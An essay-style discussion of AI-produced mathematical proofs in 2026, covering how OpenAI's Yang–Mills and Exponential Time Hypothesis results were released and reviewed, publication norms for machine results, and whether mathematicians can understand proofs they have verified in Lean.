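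The committee's verdict and the code came out together, so the public never had only the committee's word. Most readers still relied on it because they could not run Lean or judge the statement. But the committee's word was a better reason to believe the result than the company's had been two weeks earlier, because other experts now had the code and could contradict the committee.

The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November. The pages added little to the Lean code for a reader who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true. They also needed separate checking, because a Lean proof may not follow the paper it accompanies, as Bastounis and colleagues found with Navier–Stokes. Woit described the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material as mainly a check that the Lean version agreed with the written claims.

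Access to the manuscript mattered more for the rest of the announcement. OpenAI had also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the strong force, and of what UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* calls "a unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. When Woit read the manuscript, he found a theory with no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses, and he called the company's description fraudulent. Whether or not that word is fair, a theory without a Higgs field does not fit the description well. For about a month, nobody outside the company and the committee could have pointed out this mismatch with confidence.

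### Why the committee kept the proof, and why mathematicians objected

In its later statement, the committee said OpenAI had brought it an important claim it had neither expected nor asked for. It wrote that "we thought it our responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it", and compared this to the screening of papers on a preprint server. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* gives another reason, that the physicists wanted to write their own account first.

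The committee's caution has some merit, given the errors in the 722 papers OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. A group that checks and explains a proof before outsiders try to read it could prevent a lot of wasted effort.

The comparison with screening fails, however, because the moderators of a preprint server hold back the title and abstract along with the paper. One critic pointed out that the extraordinary claim was already public and only the argument for it was missing. Withholding the proof kept people from checking a doubtful claim without stopping it from spreading. The wish to be convinced first also cannot explain why the committee continued to withhold the written proof after 10 November, when it said it was satisfied. In *Getting Access*, Woit complained that the physicists were still keeping the material "secret for their own use".

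OpenAI had been advised against this arrangement. In September it had announced the formation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who include Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026), OpenAI does not pay them, and they may publish advice that it has not asked for. On 25 October, the day before the announcement, AGMAI recommended that companies should not choose in advance which people receive a result and present it to everyone else. It gave three reasons:

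- **Unequal access.** People who receive a proof early can begin work that builds on it while their competitors wait. The physicists had about a month's start on the written proof. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that they would also get the credit for the explanations they wrote.
- **Borrowed reputation.** The public may believe a claim because famous people are examining it, even if they have not reached a conclusion.
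- **Biased selection.** A company can pick reviewers who are friendly to it, or whose expertise lies slightly to one side of the problem. Woit complained that Jaffe was the only member of the committee who specialised in rigorous constructions of quantum field theories.

Biased selection matters a great deal for the question the committee answered, which was whether the formal statement is the right one. It matters least for the checking done in Lean, since the kernel returns the same result whoever runs it.

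AGMAI proposed that companies instead put results in scientific repositories they do not control, add Lean proofs, explain how they chose the problems, and pay for experts to study the output. After the announcement, it called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details. An earlier AGMAI statement, which Woit quotes in *A Modest Proposal*, went further, saying of the companies, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The Indian Express's *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* attributes these demands to a worry that the laboratories will get ahead of everyone else and create a two-tier system.

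AI companies can also use AGMAI's reputation for publicity. When OpenAI released the 722 papers, it said it was consulting the group. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, replied that OpenAI was ignoring AGMAI's central request. Hairer had already told the blog *Proofs and Prompts* that it would be very naive to think the laboratories would not try to fit whatever the group said into their own publicity.

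### Whether the theorem is half of the prize problem

Once the Lean code was public, Woit made a different objection. He accepted that OpenAI had proved something, but argued that it was not existence in the sense the official problem requires.

A simple list of numbers shows what he had in mind:

0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99, 0.999, −0.999, …

These numbers do not approach a single value. But they all lie between −1 and 1, and a standard theorem guarantees that any infinite list of numbers in a limited range contains an infinite selection that does approach one. For example, the positive numbers approach 1 and the negative ones approach −1. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a compactness argument. It proves that there is at least one limit but not that there is only one, and it may reveal little about what any of the limits is like.

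Similarly, someone might show that the predictions of Yang–Mills theory stay within bounds as the box grows. Some sequence of growing boxes would then lead to a limiting theory, but another sequence might lead to a different one. Jaffe and Witten write that existence in this weak sense does not count as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms (the general rules for a quantum field theory). Woit argued that OpenAI had proved only weak existence, without the mass gap or anything comparable, so calling the theorem part of the prize problem was extremely misleading.

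Some of the facts he relies on appear in the paper itself. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper disclaims any proof of the mass gap or of the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. The paper does reach infinite volume, so Woit's first suspicion was too pessimistic.

The main reply is the committee's verdict that the model had cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. Jaffe, who helped write the official wording, was a member of the committee. Witten, the other author, praised the proof as a "very important milestone", but that is not a ruling on the wording. In an earlier discussion on Woit's blog, one reader had also objected to Woit's calling the mass gap the hard part, because mathematical physicists had failed for decades to prove existence as well. Another thought a mass gap would not settle the matter anyway, because theories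 other than Yang–Mills can have one, and said there was no standard list of tests for having found the right theory.

Woit's reading of the wording seems more natural if the theorem establishes only that the limit exists. If it also establishes that the limit satisfies the axioms, the committee has a reasonable case, because the official text is unclear about whether that would be enough without the mass gap. The theorem itself is not in doubt, since Lean accepted a proof of a definite statement and the disagreement is about what to call that statement. Outsiders could not properly debate this before 10 November because they did not have the statement.

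### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, published at once

On the day of the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI also published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. Hundreds of papers had relied on this to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI's model found an algorithm for which the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. (An algorithm that took 2 to the power √*n* steps would be an example.)

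Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) dates the refutation to 16 October and the Lean check to the next day. OpenAI again chose the experts: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who was well known for doubting it. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that they had the proof for about ten days before publication. But they did not control its release, and SMARTmania reports that they were not paid and had signed no confidentiality agreement.

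They also tried to stop anyone from using their reputations to vouch for the result, writing in an open letter that their participation did not certify it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, and that the company agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said, "A company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment."

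On 26 October, a reader could therefore run the Lean proof of this result and compare its statement with the hypothesis, which nobody could do for Yang–Mills theory until 10 November. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, as any bound of this kind would, but, as with the Navier–Stokes estimate, the Lean check does not cover the paper's exact bound.

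Anthropic published its own refutation within hours. Researchers had posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. An expert could then believe the result after reading a short argument, without relying on either company or on Lean. Openness may not be the only reason for the speed, since the argument was probably much easier to simplify than 1,147 pages of quantum field theory. But researchers need access to a proof before they can simplify it, and within hours of the committee releasing the Yang–Mills code, other groups began using AI agents to turn it into readable documents.

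Of the two results, only the refutation might have given OpenAI a reason for secrecy. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT could in principle weaken encryption, while the Yang–Mills proof posed no comparable danger. One of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was whether the new algorithms did weaken encryption. The company told him it had checked and was reasonably confident that they did not.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

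Before either result appeared, mathematicians had set out standards for such releases in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands. A working group published it on 2 June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. In August, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for those worried about AI's effect on the field, including the signatories.

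Three of its demands bear on what a reader can rely on:

- **Disclosure.** Authors should say which automated tools they used and how much computing, preferably in a separate section of the paper.
- **Independent verification.** Others must be able to check an argument, and in principle should need no proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it. For results from automated tools, the declaration suggests safeguards such as a human description of the central argument, a formal proof or outside review before submission. Press releases may support publication but cannot replace scrutiny by other mathematicians.
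- **Human responsibility.** Responsibility for correctness, and for accurate citations, "remains exclusively with the human authors". Nobody should give credit or responsibility to an automated system.

The declaration asks collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet at least these standards.

The Yang–Mills release met the standard of verification badly for two weeks and fairly well after that. OpenAI's fault was announcing the result before anyone outside the company and the committee could check it. The committee's review was reasonable, since outside review is one of the safeguards that the declaration suggests. There would have been much less to object to if OpenAI had said nothing until 10 November and then published the statement, the code, the assessment and the manuscript together. It could have protected its claim to be first by publishing a hash of the file on 16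 October, though it had little need to, since Engadget reports that it wanted no academic credit.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meets this standard much better. So does a third result from 26 October, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves behave. On the advice of outside experts, OpenAI published that proof directly rather than through a chosen group. This gave every mathematician the same access but left open who would explain the proof.

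Disclosure was weaker in all three cases because OpenAI used internal models that outsiders could not run. Woit wants companies to publish the prompts, agents and training data behind a result, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. One reader of his blog answered that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. That is right about whether to believe the theorem, but anyone who wants to know who deserves credit, or how likely the model is to solve the next problem, needs the information Woit asks for.

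None of the releases fits the rule about responsibility. The paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis lists only "OpenAI" as its author, and Anthropic's lists "Claude (Anthropic)", which credits an automated system, contrary to the declaration. OpenAI declined academic credit, but that does not make anyone answerable for mistakes, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were careful not to take on that responsibility. The Yang–Mills committee came closer, because five named physicists vouched for the formal statement, though not for every page of the manuscript. So for a short time, the more secretive release had the clearer human responsibility. But when the statement and code are public from the start, any expert can check them and put their own name to the result without waiting for the company to choose them.

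## Understanding, which neither ground guarantees

The five physicists who vouched for OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem also said they did not claim to fully understand its proof. They had good grounds for believing the theorem, but they lacked some of the understanding that mathematicians usually expect from a proof.

To understand a result is to grasp why it holds and to be able to use the reasons elsewhere. Take the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, which has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Anna believes this because she read it in a system's output. Bernard has checked and accepted every line of a proof that *a*, *b* and *c* would all have to be even, so that a solution could be halved forever. Suppose we change the coefficient 3 to 5. Anna cannot tell whether the new equation has a solution. Bernard can find out by repeating the whole argument with the 5, but if he has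 noticed that the 3 matters only because it is odd, he can answer at once that there is still no solution. He can also see that changing the 4 to a 5 instead would break the argument, which requires an even right-hand side. That equation does have a solution, *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, since 2 + 3 = 5.

Whether or not Bernard had noticed any of this, he knew that the original theorem was true. Understanding also comes in degrees, so he might see why the 3 can change without seeing why *n* must be at least 3.

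### Whether testimony can pass it on

Linda Zagzebski, who defends deference to epistemic authorities, thinks that one person cannot give another understanding directly, and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a pupil comes to understand. Alison Hills gives a reason in "Understanding Why" (2016). On her account, people who understand why something is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. These are abilities, which people do not normally gain just by hearing a sentence.

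Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire supports this view. A child asks why the house burned down, and her father tells her that the wiring was faulty. She may now know why it burned down, but if she has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, she doesn't understand why.

Paulina Sliwa replies that understanding why something happened is just knowing why it happened. On this view, a fire officer has the same kind of understanding as the child, but much more of it, and testimony can pass it on like other knowledge. Kenneth Boyd makes the more limited claim that testimony can give understanding when the explanation is easy for the hearer to grasp. An adult who already knows that bad wiring overheats needs only her neighbour's word that the wiring was faulty to understand why the fire happened.

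Boyd seems right about the adult, but Hills could reply that the adult already had most of the abilities. Both can agree that an explanation helps only if the hearer has the background to use it. When a learned system proves something new, even the best expert may lack that background.

### A proof its best reader could not explain

Henry Yuen was in this position in August 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a problem he had left open ten years earlier. The problem concerns games in which a referee questions two players who cannot communicate.

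Suppose the referee gives Anna and Bernard a random bit each, 0 or 1. Each must name one of the two players and state that player's bit, and they win if their answers match and are correct. Whichever player they name, the other has to guess, so they win half the time. If they play two separate rounds, they win both a quarter of the time. But if the referee hands out the bits for both rounds at once, they can win both half the time. They agree to name Anna in the first round and Bernard in the second. In both rounds, Anna states her own first bit and Bernard states his own second bit, so they win both rounds whenever those two bits are equal.

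So the chance of winning many rounds at once cannot be found just by multiplying the chances of winning each round. Ran Raz proved that if the players cannot always win a game, their chance of winning every round still shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. In 2016 Yuen proved a weaker bound for players who share entangled quantum particles, which guarantees only that the chance shrinks polynomially. The OpenAI model proved the exponential bound for these players too.

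Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that the proof is correct, since it reportedly comes with a Lean version. He thought he might need an afternoon to check the calculations, but he would still not know "why this was an approach that would've made sense in the first place", whether some wider theory made the approach obvious, or what else the same techniques could prove. OpenAI had released an account of the model's reasoning, but it went straight from the problem statement to the crucial construction. Yuen spent about an hour questioning ChatGPT and found its mixture of jargon from several fields frustrating.

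Yuen wrote this within days of receiving the proof, and he expected to understand it better with time. But hardly anyone was better prepared to read it, since the proof starts where his own paper stopped. If checking every line were enough to understand a proof, he could have expected to understand this one the same day.

In October OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, the result spared Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, some technical complications in his own work. Kim was glad the problem was solved, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and he thought this put everybody in a very strange position.

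Even the person who announces a proof may not understand it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Levent Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts of the Riemann hypothesis proof that Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". This would have been very unlikely for most of the history of mathematics, because people could check a proof only by following its reasoning.

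### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston's essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) is the best-known statement of why this matters. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) notes that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Thurston wrote that the measure of success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", a line that The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes. He thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

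Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and he proved so many theorems so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field. Some warned students that he was exhausting the subject, but he did not believe it was exhausted. He concluded that people had wanted understanding, and he had given them answers in papers that few could follow. When he later proved a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and that field grew.

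In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists said they feared that AI companies would do something similar to mathematics as a whole. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes famous problems as landmarks by which mathematicians could measure their understanding. Solving one had been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", and years of talks and simplification would follow, ideally ending in a textbook that a student could read. But solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and the signatories warn that mass-producing true-or-false statements could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They still say AI could speed up genuine understanding.

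The argument depends on an old connection between solving a problem and having new ideas about it. When only people solved hard problems, a solution was good evidence of insight that others could share. The Navier–Stokes proof weakened this connection. Two weeks after its release, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", but added that it could help the field after some serious rewriting (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

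Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong.

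Gowers also gives an example of what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He never found a proof, but when teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them far better than he otherwise would have. A machine's answer to the original question would not have given him that understanding, and might have stopped him from trying.

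### What a bare truth is good for

Much of mathematics uses theorems without using their proofs. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than

√*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

whenever *x* is at least 2,657. For *x* = 10⁴⁰ the limit is about 3.7 × 10²⁰. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes up to that point, so the estimate is right to about 17 figures. Anyone who knows that the hypothesis is true can now rely on this without understanding a line of Alpöge's proof. As Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* points out, a great many other results had also been waiting on the hypothesis.

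Knowing that the hypothesis is true, even without understanding why, also saves people from searching for a counterexample. Some people want to know the answer for its own sake. According to Vedomosti's *FT*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would otherwise probably have died without knowing.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends this way of working in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He observes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and concludes that verified machine proofs add to their tools. This is convincing for a theorem that people use as it stands, but less so for one they need to adapt. June Huh, who signed the declaration, told Korea JoongAng Daily that solving a major problem matters because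 it lets people ask the next question (*Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI's ability to formulate mathematics' next big*).

People sometimes come to understand such a result quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

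### Recovering a readable proof

People can also work backwards from a formal proof to an explanation. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* for a theorem about the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout number theory. From the third term on, the nonzero Bernoulli numbers are 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30, 5/66, −691/2730 and so on. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's last theorem for exponents that are regular primes, meaning primes *p* that do not divide the numerator of any of these fractions up to a point that depends on *p*. The prime 691 is not regular, because it divides the numerator of −691/2730.

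The theorem concerns a weaker property. Chen and colleagues call a prime partially regular if it passes Kummer's test for the fractions numbered up to about √*p*/(ln *p*)^α, where α is any fixed number greater than 1/2. They asked AxiomProver, an AI tool from Axiom Math, to prove that almost all primes are partially regular. Given only the claim in ordinary mathematical language, it produced a formal statement and a Lean proof of about 3,500 lines. Over 1,000 of those lines prove a consequence of a classical theorem that a human author would just cite.

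The researchers then wrote a proof for human readers without using AI. They describe this as much more than reformatting. The Lean file spelled out every routine detail and followed whatever route suited the software library, so they had to work out the ideas behind it and decide what to omit. In outline, the argument they recovered is:

1. Take all the primes up to a large number X, and let *m* be √X/(ln X)^α. Apart from a few small exceptions, any prime that fails the test divides one of the first *m* numerators, so it also divides the product of them all.
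2. The numerators grow at a known rate, so their product has at most a constant times *m*² ln *m* digits.
3. A number with D digits has at most about D/ln D different prime factors, up to a constant. So the number of primes that fail is at most a constant times *m*².
4. *m*² equals X/(ln X)^2α, but there are about X/ln X primes up to X. Since 2α is greater than 1, the share of primes that fail shrinks towards zero.

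A reader can now see where the square root comes from. There are *m* numerators with up to about *m* ln *m* digits each, so at most roughly *m*² primes can divide them. That bound has to be small compared with the number of primes. The argument uses very little about Bernoulli numbers except their size, so it should also work for other sequences that grow no faster. Chen and colleagues say a version does hold for a wider family of Bernoulli numbers.

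A second AxiomProver result led to a similar generalisation. *Record Compositions of Alternating Permutations and Noncommutative Symmetric Functions* (Chen, Mogielnicki and Ono, 2026) counts arrangements of numbers that alternately fall and rise. The paper gives a readable proof, isolates the mechanism behind it, and uses that mechanism to prove a more general theorem.

These are favourable cases. Experts already knew the methods behind the theorem on primes, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 5,000 times as long. Aryal (2026) gives another reason to expect difficulty in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, which compares 96 of OpenAI's formal projects with Mathlib. Proving a repeated piece once, as a lemma, and reusing it makes a proof shorter. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible shortening, while Mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. The intermediate claims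 in OpenAI's proofs were also less useful, since 40 per cent of the proofs would have been shorter without them, against 13 per cent in Mathlib. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a proof is to understand, but reusable lemmas are often what readers most want to learn from a proof.

Unfamiliar ideas may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together.

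### When trust itself depends on understanding

Someone who applies Schoenfeld's bound exactly as he stated it can be just as sure of it without understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kim's position is less secure because, according to a late November report by 72news.ru, nobody had yet checked the Hodge proof. Until people can follow that proof or a computer checks it, any work that uses the result could fail if the proof is wrong.

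When no computer has checked a proof, a missing explanation can be a warning. Yuen complained that OpenAI's paper dwelt on routine preparation and introduced the crucial step deep in the text without comment. He said that a paper like this would normally make him suspect that its authors were hiding something. The Lean proof largely removes that suspicion about whether the theorem is true. Without it, an expert would have good reason to check the crucial step first.

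Understanding also helps people notice a wrong statement. Suppose a Lean file stated that almost all primes are partially regular even when α is 1/4. A kernel might accept it because of a faulty definition. But anyone who knew the argument would be suspicious, because *m*² would then be larger than the number of primes up to X, and the argument would prove nothing. A reader who knew only that a checker had accepted the earlier theorem would have no reason to doubt the new one.

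People also need understanding to judge how far a result extends. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem leaves open whether a fluid could still reach infinite speed with no outside force. Someone who understood what the force did in the proof could have judged whether it was essential, well before Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof without it in November.

People can at least read off the conditions under which a theorem is certain to hold, whereas a medical prediction comes with no such list. The program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk looked dangerous only to people who knew why those patients had done well.
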